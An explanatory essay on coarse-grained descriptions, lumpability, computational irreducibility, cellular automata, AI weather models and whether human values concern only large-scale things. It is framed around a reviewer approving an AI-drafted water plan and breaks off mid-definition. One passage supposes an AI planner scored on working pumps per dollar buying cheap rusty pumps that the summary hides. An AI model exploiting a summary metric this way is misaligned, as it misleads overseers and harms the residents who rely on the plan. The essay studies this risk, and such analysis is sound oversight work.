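# Whether the outcomes humans care about are coarse-grained or depend on micro-level detail

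## What does it mean for an outcome to be coarse-grained?

Anyone who approves a large plan works from a summary of its consequences. Suppose a city has to choose how to supply itself with water for the next thirty years, and an AI system that models pipes, rainfall, prices and repairs better than any official has drawn up a proposal. The reviewer gets a ten-page summary that covers the litres available per household in a dry year, the expected number of interruptions, the cost and the effect on the river. It leaves out which street loses pressure on which afternoon, which valve sticks, and who is ill at home when it does. No reviewer could read all of that, and most of it seems not to matter, but it is hard to say which details can safely be left out and why.

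Part of the answer depends on what people care about. If they care about large-scale quantities, such as the total harm from interruptions, a good summary may hold everything the reviewer needs. But the ten pages may lack the one fact that should have stopped the plan if people care about particulars, or if particulars determine the large-scale quantities. Complexity scientists study when large-scale behaviour follows laws of its own, moral philosophers ask what has value, and social scientists test how well anyone can forecast lives and institutions. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, need results from all three fields. These fields use different words for much the same ideas, so this section starts by defining terms.

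### States and classes

The fine-grained state, or microstate, of a system is a complete description of it. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, writes of a state that describes the environment "down to the last detail". How much detail that requires depends on the laws used to describe how the system changes. In an example from Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, the microstate of a flock of N birds is the position and velocity of every bird, or 6N numbers, because the rule that moves the birds depends only on these. The microstate of a city would include every pipe joint, every resident and, if the laws are those of physics, every molecule.

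A coarse-grained description sorts these states into classes and treats all the members of a class as the same. Formally, it is a map $\phi$ that takes each fine-grained state $x$ to a class $\phi(x)$. The classes form a partition, so every state belongs to exactly one of them. "Reservoir between 60 and 70 per cent full" is a class with an astronomical number of members. To predict where the flock's centre will be, fifteen numbers may be enough: three for the centre, three for the total momentum, and nine for an ellipsoid that fits the flock's shape. Whether they are enough depends on how the birds react to one another. Wolpert and colleagues add a similar caveat about economies. A list of the condition of every firm might be enough to forecast national output, or it might forecast badly because output depends on how people in different firms affect each other.

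A classification can fit the definition of $\phi$ without being useful. For example, sorting the city's possible states by whether the reservoir holds an odd or even number of water molecules is also a coarse-graining. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) judges a summary by the questions people use it to answer, and uses the programming term "leaky" for a summary that gives different answers from the real system. Here, the reviewer's question is whether the plan is good enough to approve.

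### Three conditions for a summary to suffice

For that question a summary is enough if it meets three conditions, which are easy to run together and which fail for different reasons.

Value must be constant within each class. If $V(x)$ is the value of the fine-grained outcome $x$, there has to be some function $v$ of the classes such that

$$V(x) = v(\phi(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

A summary is enough to judge an outcome only if any two outcomes with the same summary are equally good, and whether they are is partly an ethical question. In *On Weights and Measures*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) described principles of social judgement as constraints on information. Each principle excludes some facts, so changing those facts doesn't change the verdict. Majority voting, an example in Sen's *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* (2011), counts votes but ignores how strongly people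 feel and how rich or poor they are. Similarly, a reviewer who simply adds up welfare doesn't need to know who is affected, but one who thinks a family has a right to its well needs to know whose well would run dry.

Philosophers call the underlying relation supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* entry gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Many philosophers accept an ethical version, stated in the encyclopedia's *Supervenience in Ethics* entry, that two states of affairs cannot differ ethically unless they also differ in some natural respect. This is much weaker than the condition on summaries, because the natural difference can be arbitrarily small, whereas a summary suffices only if every ethical difference shows up as a difference between classes. *Supervenience* also gives the example of a perfect forger who copies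 El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy still differs from the original, because El Greco did not paint it. Anyone who thinks such a difference matters should let $x$ stand for a whole history, since even a complete snapshot of the present would leave that difference out.

The description must also be closed. A closed description is a coarse-grained description whose present value fixes the probabilities of its own future values, with no help from the details it leaves out. For Markov chains, which are processes that jump between states with probabilities depending only on the present state, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact test around 1960 and named the property lumpability. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem. Take any two classes $C_i$ and $C_j$. Every state in $C_i$ must have the same total probability of moving into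 $C_j$:

$$\sum_{y \in C_j} P(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C_j} P(y \mid x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in C_i.$$

Suppose a toy climate has sun, rain and snow, and bad weather tomorrow is equally likely whether it rains or snows today. Someone who records both as "bad weather" can then forecast whether tomorrow will be bad as well as someone who records which one fell. The separate chances of rain and snow tomorrow can still depend on which one fell today, as long as they add up to the same total.

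Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards, has a version of the same idea called bisimulation. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) defines two states as equivalent if, for every available action, they bring the same immediate reward and the same total probability of reaching each class of equivalent states. This combines the first two conditions in one definition, with reward in place of value. The phrase "for every available action" matters a good deal to a reviewer, because a description of the city's pumps may be closed while operators run them at normal pressure and stop being closed once a new plan has them run harder.

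A more general notion also covers processes with memory. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call a large-scale process $Z$ informationally closed with respect to the fine-grained process $X$ beneath it when

$$I(Z_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Someone who knew the entire microscopic past would predict the large-scale future no better than someone who knew only the large-scale past. Their model for this is software. When a computer executes the instruction c = a + b, the result depends on a and b, and the spins of the electrons in the transistors make no difference to it.

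Finally, the coarse prediction must be quick enough to compute to be useful. Even an accurate forecast of next year's water supply is useless if it takes two years to run. The obstacle is computational irreducibility, an idea popularized by the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its exact outcome with substantially less computation than it takes to run the process itself. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) distinguish this from chaos. Forecasts of a chaotic system fail because tiny measurement errors grow, whereas an irreducible process has no computational shortcut even for a forecaster with perfect data. They also consider Wolfram's informal definition, that reaching the nth state requires computing every earlier one, too strict. A method that computed slightly altered copies of every state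 and corrected only the last would count as a counterexample, even though it saved no work. Their revised definition allows for such near-copies, and they prove that if a process is irreducible in this sense, no computation of its nth state is faster than simulating it.

A process can be irreducible at one level of description and not at another. Nobody can practically track the air in a room molecule by molecule, yet the air obeys the gas law $pV = nRT$. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes from such cases that irreducibility often reflects a failure to find the right variables. But a coarse description can itself be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, which studies cellular automata (rows of cells that change by a simple local rule), therefore distinguishes two properties. A system is "compactable"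 if it has a coarse-graining that runs by its own rule, and "predictable" only if the system or one of its coarse-grainings also has a shortcut. It is not known whether cities have either property. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), which applies these ideas to law, warns that nobody has shown that regulatory systems are irreducible, or that social behaviour is fully computable.

Each of the three conditions is easy to meet alone. A description that puts every possible outcome in a single class is closed and takes no computation to run, but it is useless for judging the plan. Reporting every detail meets the first two conditions, but nobody can read the result. The summary could also be a single number, the value of the outcome, so that $V(x) = v(\phi(x))$ holds trivially, but a reviewer who gets only that number can't check it. If a wholly trustworthy party had run a complete simulation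 and reported the result, the summary would need only constancy of value. Closure and ease of computation are needed so that the reviewer, or another model working without the details, can test the forecast.

### A pump with three states

An example shows how one of the first two conditions can hold without the other. A pump is sound, rusty or failed. The summary has two entries: "working" for sound and rusty pumps, and "failed" for the rest. Residents care only whether water comes out. Nobody repairs a failed pump, and a pump stays sound or stays rusty until it fails.

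| Hidden state | Entry in the summary | Chance of being failed next year, case A | Chance of being failed next year, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Working | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rusty | Working | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Failed | Failed | 1 | 1 |

In case A the description is closed. A working pump has a 0.9 chance of lasting each year, whatever its hidden state, so the chance that it still runs after three years is $0.9^3$, or about 73 per cent. Opening the casing to check for rust would not help an inspector predict the water supply.

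In case B value still depends only on whether a pump is "working" or "failed", but the forecast also depends on whether it is rusty. A sound pump still has a 73 per cent chance of surviving three years, while a rusty one has $0.5^3$, about 13 per cent. Averaging over the two does not restore a simple rule. If half the city's pumps are rusty, 30 per cent of all the pumps fail in the first year. Most of those are rusty, so a larger share of the survivors are sound, and only about 24 per cent of them fail in the second year, although no pump has improved. An official who projected the first year's rate forward would expect 34 per cent of the pumps to be running after three years, but the true figure is about 43 per cent.

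If every pump had been sound at the start, the same two-entry summary would have worked perfectly. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* defines a chain as strongly lumpable if the coarse description works from every starting distribution, and weakly lumpable if it works from at least one. A city that checks its summary against decades of records from sound pumps has established only weak lumpability, so the summary may fail if the city plans to use a different kind of pump.

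Ferns and colleagues describe a mechanical procedure, published by Givan, Dean and Greig in 2003, for finding how much detail a summary needs. It starts with all states in one class and splits the class wherever members differ in reward. It then splits any class whose members differ in their chances of reaching the other classes, and repeats this until nothing more splits. In case A this stops at "working" and "failed". In case B it goes one step further and separates sound from rusty. Nobody can run this procedure on a real city, let alone on human values, but it lets us ask precisely how many more distinctions people have to draw in order to predict the ones they care about for their own sake.

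Exact equality is too strict in practice, as Ferns and colleagues complain. If rusty pumps failed at a rate of 0.11 a year and sound ones at 0.10, the procedure would separate them, even though their average lives would be about nine and ten years, a difference few reviewers would mind. At a rate of 0.5, the average life would be only two years, a much larger difference. Ferns and colleagues therefore measure how far apart two states are, instead of asking only whether they are equivalent. They start from a bound on the difference between the two states' long-run values under the best available choices. This difference is no more than the gap in immediate reward plus the discounted gap in the expected value of where each state leads, for whichever action makes that sum largest. Real summaries can achieve only approximate closure, so the size of the error matters, as does how long it has to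 build up.

### Three ways detail can matter

A detail can be part of what makes an outcome good or bad. If it matters whose well runs dry, two outcomes with the same total water shortage can differ in value. Forecasting the total more accurately won't capture that difference, so a summary of the outcome has to include whose wells run dry.

People can also care about a detail only because it causes large-scale differences, as with rust in case B. The reviewer can ask for the missing fact or accept a range, here a failure rate between 10 and 50 per cent. The range may be good enough if the plan would be worth approving even at a 50 per cent failure rate.

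A planner can also exploit details that a summary leaves out. Suppose the AI system gets credit for the number of working pumps per dollar, and rusty pumps are cheaper. It will tend to buy rusty pumps, even without malice, because a search for the best figures in a summary favours saving money on anything the summary omits. Millidge measures leaks by comparing the real system with one in which the unknown details are as spread out as the summary permits. That is a sensible guess about gas molecules, which nobody has arranged, but a poor one about pumps that somebody has picked. So a summary can be reliable for plans that people drew up without trying to score well on it, but unreliable for the plan that scores best.

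The same theory can also help people who oversee AI systems. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how detailed an artificial world must be for engineers to test an AI system in it before release. They point out that simulating the quantum dynamics of the whole planet to test a simple robot would take too much computation and be mostly pointless. The simulation only needs to keep what affects the link between the system's actions and the outcomes that reach it. But this standard merges states that the system cannot tell apart, and people may care about some of the differences between them. Engineers would have to add those differences to the list of outcomes by hand.

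A coarse-grained outcome can still be hard to predict. Whether the main dam breaks within thirty years is a yes-or-no matter, about as coarse as a fact can be, but it may depend on a crack that nobody has measured. Even a closed description only fixes probabilities. In case A, the reviewer knows everything relevant about a working pump and still cannot say which year it will fail.

A coarse-grained description can also be long. Whether a household has drinkable water tomorrow is a fact far above the level of molecules, and it is usually easy to forecast, but the full list for a city of 400,000 households has 400,000 entries. A reviewer who wants only the total can read it in one line, but one who thinks it matters which households go without water needs their addresses, which will fill more than ten pages if the plan cuts off enough of them.

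## Can large-scale behaviour be predicted when the details cannot?

Large-scale quantities in a gas are easy to forecast without following the details, because the collisions of its molecules average out. Finding a predictable quantity in a computationally irreducible system would be more informative. Cellular automata are the standard place to look, because some are probably irreducible and all are simple enough for a computer to try thousands of possible summaries and check each one exactly.

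### Rules that have to be run

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, that all change together in steps. A cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Wolfram numbered them by writing black as 1 and white as 0 and reading the eight outputs as a binary number, starting with the output for three black cells.

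Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A stretch of black cells with white on either side therefore loses one cell from each end at every step. One can work out without running the rule that a stretch of 1,000 black cells will disappear in exactly 500 steps.

Rule 110, or 01101110, is just as short, but it produces small structures that travel along the row and collide in complicated ways. With the right starting row, these collisions can carry out any computation a computer can perform. A general method for telling whether such a row will ever settle down would therefore also show whether any computer program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, and no general method can solve it.

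Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by their appearance. Some settle into a uniform row, some end in repeating or nested patterns, some look random, and some, like rule 110, have structures that interact against a regular background. He conjectured that most rules in the last two classes are computationally irreducible. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, derives irreducibility from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations. If so, a brain or a computer has no general advantage over the system it is trying to predict. The principle is also a conjecture. When Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the 256 rules, rule 110 was the only one they knew to have been proved irreducible.

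### Looking for a coarser rule

In 2004 these two physicists tried to replace each rule with a coarser one. Their method first groups the cells into blocks of $N$. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, a computer runs the original rule for $N$ steps and records what the middle block has become. Nothing outside the three blocks can affect the middle block in that time, because influence spreads by only one cell per step.

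The next step is to choose a map $P$ that turns each block into a single new cell, which throws information away. The attempt succeeds if the new cell for the middle block, after the $N$ steps, depends only on the three new cells at the start. That dependence is then a rule for the coarse cells, and

$$P(f_A^{N}(a)) = f_B(P(a)) \quad \text{for every starting row } a,$$

where $f_A$ is one step of the original rule and $f_B$ is one step of the coarse rule. Running the cells for $N$ steps and then coarse-graining gives the same row as coarse-graining first and then taking one coarse step. A description that passes this test is closed, exactly and with no probabilities involved.

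In their fuller 2006 account, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld work through the example of rule 128 with blocks of two cells. A coarse cell is black only if both of its cells are black. After two steps of rule 128, the middle pair of six cells is all black only if all six were black at the start, which means all three coarse cells were black. The coarse rule is therefore also rule 128.

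No coarse rule works under a different map, in which a coarse cell is black if at least one of its two cells is black. Six black cells and six cells that alternate between black and white both become three black coarse cells. Two steps later, the middle two cells are black in the first case and white in the second, and a coarse rule can't produce both results from the same three coarse cells.

Rule 146 produces behaviour that looks random. A cell turns black if all three cells are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black. If cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all its cells are black, the coarse pattern of blocks follows rule 128. Large solid black regions therefore shrink at a predictable rate, even though nobody knows how to predict the full pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells in a white block in a way that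 left the block white. The difference spread through the fine pattern without limit in space or time, but the coarse pattern stayed exactly the same.

Chaotic systems can also be disordered at the small scale and ordered at the large scale. The two physicists describe a chaotic system with two attractors, which are sets of states that the system approaches and then keeps circling. A tiny error in the starting state ruins any long forecast of the system's exact path. A forecast of which attractor it will circle may still be right, unless the system starts so close to the boundary between the two that the error determines which one it approaches.

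Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from all four classes. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether a larger search would succeed with these. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched for every reduction of one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. The earlier brute-force method would have taken around $10^{27}$ years to do this. They found 56 new reductions, but left open whether the 16 rules have any.

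One reason to expect success at larger scales is that block rules are far from random. For blocks of four, the table listing what each set of three blocks becomes is 16,384 bits long, yet a short program can generate it from the eight bits of the original rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that this regularity makes coarse-graining possible. With blocks of two, they could reduce about a third of the elementary rules to a two-colour rule, but only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules. They infer from such experiments, without proof, that nearly every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale.

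### What is left of rule 110

These counts include coarse rules that give almost no information about the original system. Rule 110 has two kinds of coarse version, and neither would help much in predicting what the row will do.

Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of rule 110 into blocks of six, which gives 64 possible blocks. They could merge two of these, leaving a coarse rule with 63 symbols. With blocks of twelve, 1,131 of the 4,096 symbols were unnecessary. But these mergers remove only distinctions that make no lasting difference. The coarse rule still reproduces everything rule 110 does in the long run, so it is just as hard to predict.

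The other kind of coarse version is easy to predict but trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If a coarse cell is black for a block that reads 01010 and white for the other 31 possible blocks, then every coarse cell is white after one step and stays white. This is rule 0, in which every cell becomes white whatever came before. The forecast holds forever, but it predicts only that one pattern will be absent. The two physicists describe this predictability as "however trivial".

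Many of the later discoveries are of this kind. Of the 56 reductions that Song and Grochow added, 32 lead to a rule that gives every cell the same colour, and 12 lead to rule 204, under which no cell ever changes. The general reason, given by Rosas and colleagues, is that any quantity that never changes is informationally closed, because its past already fixes its future. One of their examples is parity, whether the number of black cells is odd or even. Parity is perfectly predictable under some rules, but people are unlikely to care about it.

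A better example is a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, in which some entries in the rule table are free. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these so that the cell keeps its colour, they found a four-colour coarse version that tracks three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them. They had also pointed out in 2004 that an irreducible system can have a non-trivial predictable part if each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are easy to forecast, but only because the letters never affect them.

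In rule 184, the surviving variable is one people care about. A black cell represents a car on a one-lane road, which moves one place to the right if that place is empty. With blocks of two, the coarse cell records whether the block holds zero, one or two cars. These values correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam, apart from small errors at the edge of a jam. But the number of cars isn't always enough. A block of four can hold zero to four cars, which makes five possible counts, but the coarse rule that the physicists found at that size has six states, so some blocks with the same number of cars have to stay separate. Rule 184 is also one of the simpler rules, so it isn't evidence that irreducible systems tend to have useful summaries.

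A reviewer faces a harder problem than the physicists did in these searches, because the reviewer needs a particular variable, such as the number of households without water, to be predictable. The physicists started with a rule and accepted any variable that worked. With blocks of four, there are 65,534 ways to colour the blocks black or white without giving them all the same colour, and the physicists needed only one to succeed. The figure of 240 out of 256 therefore greatly overstates the chance that a variable chosen in advance will work. Israeli and Goldenfeld recognise this limit and hold that the system determines which coarse descriptions are valid, so people can only choose among those.

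### What irreducibility rules out

An approximate forecast may be good enough even if no exact coarse rule exists for the quantity a reviewer cares about. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) examines the possible meanings of "irreducible" and argues from them that computational irreducibility rules out prediction only if the forecaster has to cover every case, look infinitely far ahead or be perfectly precise.

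If it means that the halting problem applies, then no single procedure can forecast the fate of every starting row. But scientists have never needed one procedure for everything, and many procedures may still each work for a large family of rows.

Irreducibility could instead mean that no other algorithm has a running time that grows more slowly as the task gets longer. This measure of efficiency ignores constant factors. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares programs that count bacteria after $n$ generations of doubling. One adds the new bacteria one at a time, so its work roughly doubles with each generation. Another doubles the total in each generation, but with unnecessary operations. The second is far more efficient in the long run, but the first finishes sooner for the first few generations and so can predict the second one's output. Irreducibility in this sense therefore rules out a faster method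 only as $n$ goes to infinity.

Some authors instead call a process irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows an exact method that stays practical for large inputs. The standard example is finding the shortest tour through a list of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi says an exact search for 100 towns would take $10^{62}$ centuries even if every atom in the universe worked on it. But good approximate tours are easy to find, and he cites an experiment in which an amoeba found some.

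His broader point is that prediction comes in degrees. He imagines two weather forecasters who are each right on six days out of ten. One always claims to be 90 per cent sure and the other 60 per cent. On the Brier score, a standard measure that runs from zero (perfect) to two (worst), the first gets 0.66 and the second 0.48. The second is right no more often than the first, but her stated confidence matches how often she is right, which makes her forecasts more useful to someone planning for rain.

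This is a good argument against inferring "unpredictable" from "irreducible", but it doesn't show that any particular quantity can be predicted. The point about constant factors is also of little use to a reviewer, since a method that has an advantage for ten generations may not help over thirty years. The point about precision matters much more, because hardly anyone who approves a water plan needs the exact pressure in every pipe.

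Coarse-graining a cellular automaton sometimes removes its irreducibility, but Tabatabaei Ghomi claims that it always does. However we define irreducibility, he writes, "we lose it when we go to a coarse-grained view". He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, using their reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 as his example, but their results contradict him. The 63-symbol version of rule 110 is coarse-grained and still irreducible, and their distinction between "compactable" and "predictable" systems allows for such cases. For 16 rules, they found no coarse version. His main conclusion needs only the weaker claim that coarse-graining sometimes removes irreducibility.

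### The remainder that people may not care about

Wolfram allows for more prediction than he is known for. He holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict with limited effort. His example is a guarantee that the leftmost cell will always be black. He thinks science has succeeded largely by concentrating on such features.

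Wolfram also raises the possibility that the rest doesn't matter to anyone. There will always be more computations to do, he writes, but "it could still be that we as humans don't care about them". He replies in the 2023 essay that people may ignore the irreducible part at first, but that in time it will affect everything, including things they certainly care about, such as not going extinct. His example is computer networks, which automated a lot of work and then brought security problems that somebody had to deal with. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he asks a similar question about research, whether everything we ever want to know about might be reducible. He answers that we often have no choice about what to study, because nature forces it on us.

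The example supports only part of this reply. People care about a security failure because of its large-scale effects, such as shutting down hospitals or exposing their bank accounts. The small details matter here as causes, and nobody has to value them for their own sake. Irreducible details also need not affect every large-scale quantity, even eventually. The persistent structures in Albert and Culik's automaton stay in place forever, although the cells around them can carry out any computation. Whether details affect a given quantity, and how fast, depends on the system. The speed is crucial for a thirty-year plan, and irreducibility alone doesn't determine it.

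Wolfram says that much of the world has become more predictable because people have built and controlled their surroundings to make it so. For example, a pressure regulator in a water main keeps upstream variations from reaching the taps, so an engineer can forecast the supply without knowing about them. He expects a world run by AI systems to be less predictable, at least at first, because people have had little time to find the features of such systems that they can rely on.

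Wolfram has also tested how well a neural network can predict an automaton's behaviour without running every step. The network had about 800,000 parameters and was trained on 32 million examples of one automaton's evolution. Given the first half of a run, it had to predict the second. Wolfram reports that its predictions were basically right where the pattern was simple, but often only "vaguely right" where the pattern was complicated, with the details missed. Whether that is good enough depends on the question. Weather forecasting gives a better idea of how much a forecaster can gain by leaving details out.

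### Weather models that leave out the small scales

The atmosphere is a hard case because its scales interact. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) lists feedback between scales among the conditions under which a coarse description at any one scale tends to fail. In the atmosphere, errors in small, fast motions grow quickly and spread to larger ones, so more precise measurements extend the forecast by less and less, and eventually not at all. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which each improvement in precision still extends the forecast.

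One earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from data alone would require $10^{30}$ years of data. AI weather models trained on only about 40 years of data match or beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this success to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions.

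They tested the idea on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale circulation, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale processes and change about ten times as quickly. Since the researchers wrote the equations, they had perfect data at both scales. They trained networks with the same architecture on either the slow variables alone or all 264 variables, with snapshots taken every one, five or ten simulation steps.

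The networks given the least detail, only the slow variables at every tenth step, forecast those variables best. Networks given every variable at every step did worse by a factor of about seven. The coarse networks had learned the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without tracking the fast variables themselves, where errors grow rapidly. Small errors in the slow variables grew about eight times as fast in the true system as in the coarse networks.

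The slow variables here do not form a closed description, because the fast ones affect them. A forecaster who knew both perfectly and had the exact equations would predict best. But a forecaster whose knowledge of the details is imperfect can do better by leaving them out. So a more detailed model won't necessarily predict an outcome better, even when the details influence it.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, an AI model of the real atmosphere with separate networks for time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the 1-hour network. The researchers interpret the drop as a result of including faster motions, and errors in the 1-hour network grew first at small scales and then spread to larger ones, as the theory predicts. But that network must also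 run 24 times for each day of forecast, so its own errors can accumulate over more steps. It also produced more small-scale variation than the real data contain. The Lorenz experiment is clearer evidence because the researchers could vary the spatial detail as well as the time step.

The coarse models get some things wrong because they are coarse. They don't reproduce the butterfly effect, and they can run backwards, which should be practically impossible in a system with friction. One network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on real weather data could forecast 9.1 days ahead and also reconstruct the weather 6.5 days into the past. Physics-based equations break down almost at once when run in reverse, so the network must have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

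AI weather models also predict "gray swans", extremes more severe than anything in their training data, poorly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing small scales are part of the reason, and leave the question open. They warn that the issue may be more serious for climate models, which have to run for much longer. The usual accuracy scores don't answer the question, since they mostly measure large-scale patterns on ordinary days. A city can rely on such a score if it wants to know whether next week will be wet, but not if it is deciding how large a storm its dam must withstand, because that decision depends on the events these models handle worst.

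## Do human values refer only to large-scale things?

The coarse weather networks did well partly because their builders wanted to forecast only the slow variables. So whether a coarse forecast is good enough depends on what people want to know, and arguably nearly all of that concerns things of roughly human size or larger, such as friends, houses, rivers and governments. If people care about nothing smaller for its own sake, two outcomes that differ only in their molecules are equally good, and a summary can leave out the molecules without losing anything of value.

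### People, trees and cars

Wentworth (2020) makes this case in *The Pointers Problem*, arguing that the inputs to a person's values are things people infer from their senses, such as humans, trees and cars. Statisticians call these latent variables, meaning quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. The inputs can't be complete microscopic states of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They can't be sights and sounds either, because people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. Wentworth accepts that what he values depends in principle on the low-level state of the world, but adds that "I don't directly care about molecules".

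A latent variable can be very large and still be unobserved. Wentworth may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, and he may never find out. He also values the happiness of people he will never meet or think about. So a summary can omit something people care about even when it is large, as in his example of a genocide that never appears in the pictures a reviewer sees. In the city with the water plan, the reviewer may want to know whether an elderly man who has stopped answering his door is all right. A visit might settle that, but a more detailed model of the pipes won't.

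Some latent variables in a person's model correspond to nothing in the world. A person can value the happiness of ghosts, and Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for that person if there are no ghosts. His "pointers problem" is to find out what, if anything, the variables in a person's model correspond to. The system could use the person's model, but then it would repeat the person's mistakes. A more accurate model of its own may contain nothing that matches what the person cares about.

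Wentworth's claim about molecules rests on introspection, and few people would dispute it. But it is weaker than it looks, because something small can make a large thing good or bad. The smile and the grimace are both large-scale events, distinguished by the state of mind behind the face. Whether a state of mind depends on fine physical detail is a separate question.

### Could people care about what they can't comprehend?

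*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, a 2025 post on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, argues that human values could hardly have been otherwise, because people by default care only about variables that they could in principle easily comprehend or optimise (push in a direction they want). If something was too hard for people in the past to comprehend or influence, it could not have become one of their values. In this account, new values then grow out of similar older ones, as a subtle idea of fairness grows out of a cruder one.

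The words "in principle" matter here. Cave dwellers could easily change how many stone knives they had without knowing that the knives were made of quantum waves. The test is whether the thing behaves simply in ordinary conditions. One suggestion is that a few properties could be used to measure this. For example, a green ball is easy to follow if it moves continuously, smoothly and slowly and doesn't have countless parts.

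By this principle, people are most likely to care about how a diamond looks and about the lump of atoms they call a diamond. They are less likely to care about its individual atoms, which are hard to handle, and less likely still to care about the individual photons that bounce off it. They are least likely to care about the quantum entanglements between its atoms and those of other objects. For the purpose of defining values, everything too complicated to comprehend is "noise". The author adds that people still need to predict the noise, since it might accumulate into a catastrophe. So the principle doesn't cover details that matter only as causes.

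A commenter objected that people pursued good food for thousands of years without understanding what in its chemistry or in their own brains made it good. They tried things, kept what they liked, and passed on recipes that slowly improved.

The author concedes that some judgements, such as whether a song is beautiful, depend on "inscrutable brain machinery" far more complex than people's explicit reasoning. But the author argues that human values can depend only loosely on this machinery, because people don't remember experiences exactly, can't share them directly, enjoy very different ones and have little control over them. The author also distinguishes between wanting particular chemicals to produce particular tastes and wanting the existing link between chemicals and tastes to stay as it is. The first wish may require knowing chemistry, but a person who knows none can have the second.

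The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that being able to taste the dishes within reach tells people little about dishes far from any they have tried, and that their guesses get worse as the dishes get less familiar. The author answered that the proposal was meant to let an AI system draw a boundary around what people value and leave the contents alone, not to predict such judgements. The author also suggested counting the brain machinery as part of people's ability to comprehend.

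That last move protects the principle but makes it much less useful to a reviewer. If tasting counts as comprehending, then people can comprehend anything they react to, and the principle no longer implies that they could judge it from a description. A diner can't tell from a menu whether the food is good. A trace of a musty compound from the cork can also spoil a bottle of wine, so the taste people care about may depend on a detail that no reasonable summary of the meal would include. The detail matters only because it affects the taste, but people can detect it far more easily than they can describe it.

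Another commenter gave friendship as a counterexample, since we never fully comprehend a friend's mind and value friends partly for their capacity to surprise us. The author replied that people care about comprehensible properties of incomprehensible things, and gave the analogy of a random number generator in a video game. Players can't follow the generator's current value and have no reason to care about it, but they could easily want the generator to keep its present algorithm, whatever that is.

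This reply preserves the principle, but it also makes the details matter again. A person can state in one sentence the wish that a friend remain who they are, but whether a plan satisfies that wish may depend on many facts about the friend's mind that the person has never known. The same applies to an old forest or a language that people want to keep "as it is". A summary that describes such things as "preserved" is easy to read, but someone had to decide which differences count as damage in order to write it.

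The post also describes how people can judge details they don't understand. A patient who knows nothing about how the body works can still understand that something in his body could kill him, and that his doctor wants to change something without having checked whether the change is necessary. From the second fact, he can tell that the doctor doesn't respect his values. A reviewer could judge much of a technical plan this way if someone translated it correctly into statements like these.

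A third commenter doubted that humans and AI systems would agree on which variables are simple. Something simple in the system's internal representation may be complicated in a human's, and vice versa. The author thinks there are many scales of complexity and that humans and AI systems share them all. Nobody in the exchange had a proof either way, but a recent mathematical result gives conditions under which two minds with different models must share a concept.

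### When two minds must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain those predictions with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variables can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his are. The conditions for this guarantee involve two properties that a latent variable can have.

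A variable $\Lambda$ (the Greek capital lambda) has the mediation property if it accounts for everything the parts have in common. Once $\Lambda$ is known, learning about one part tells one nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

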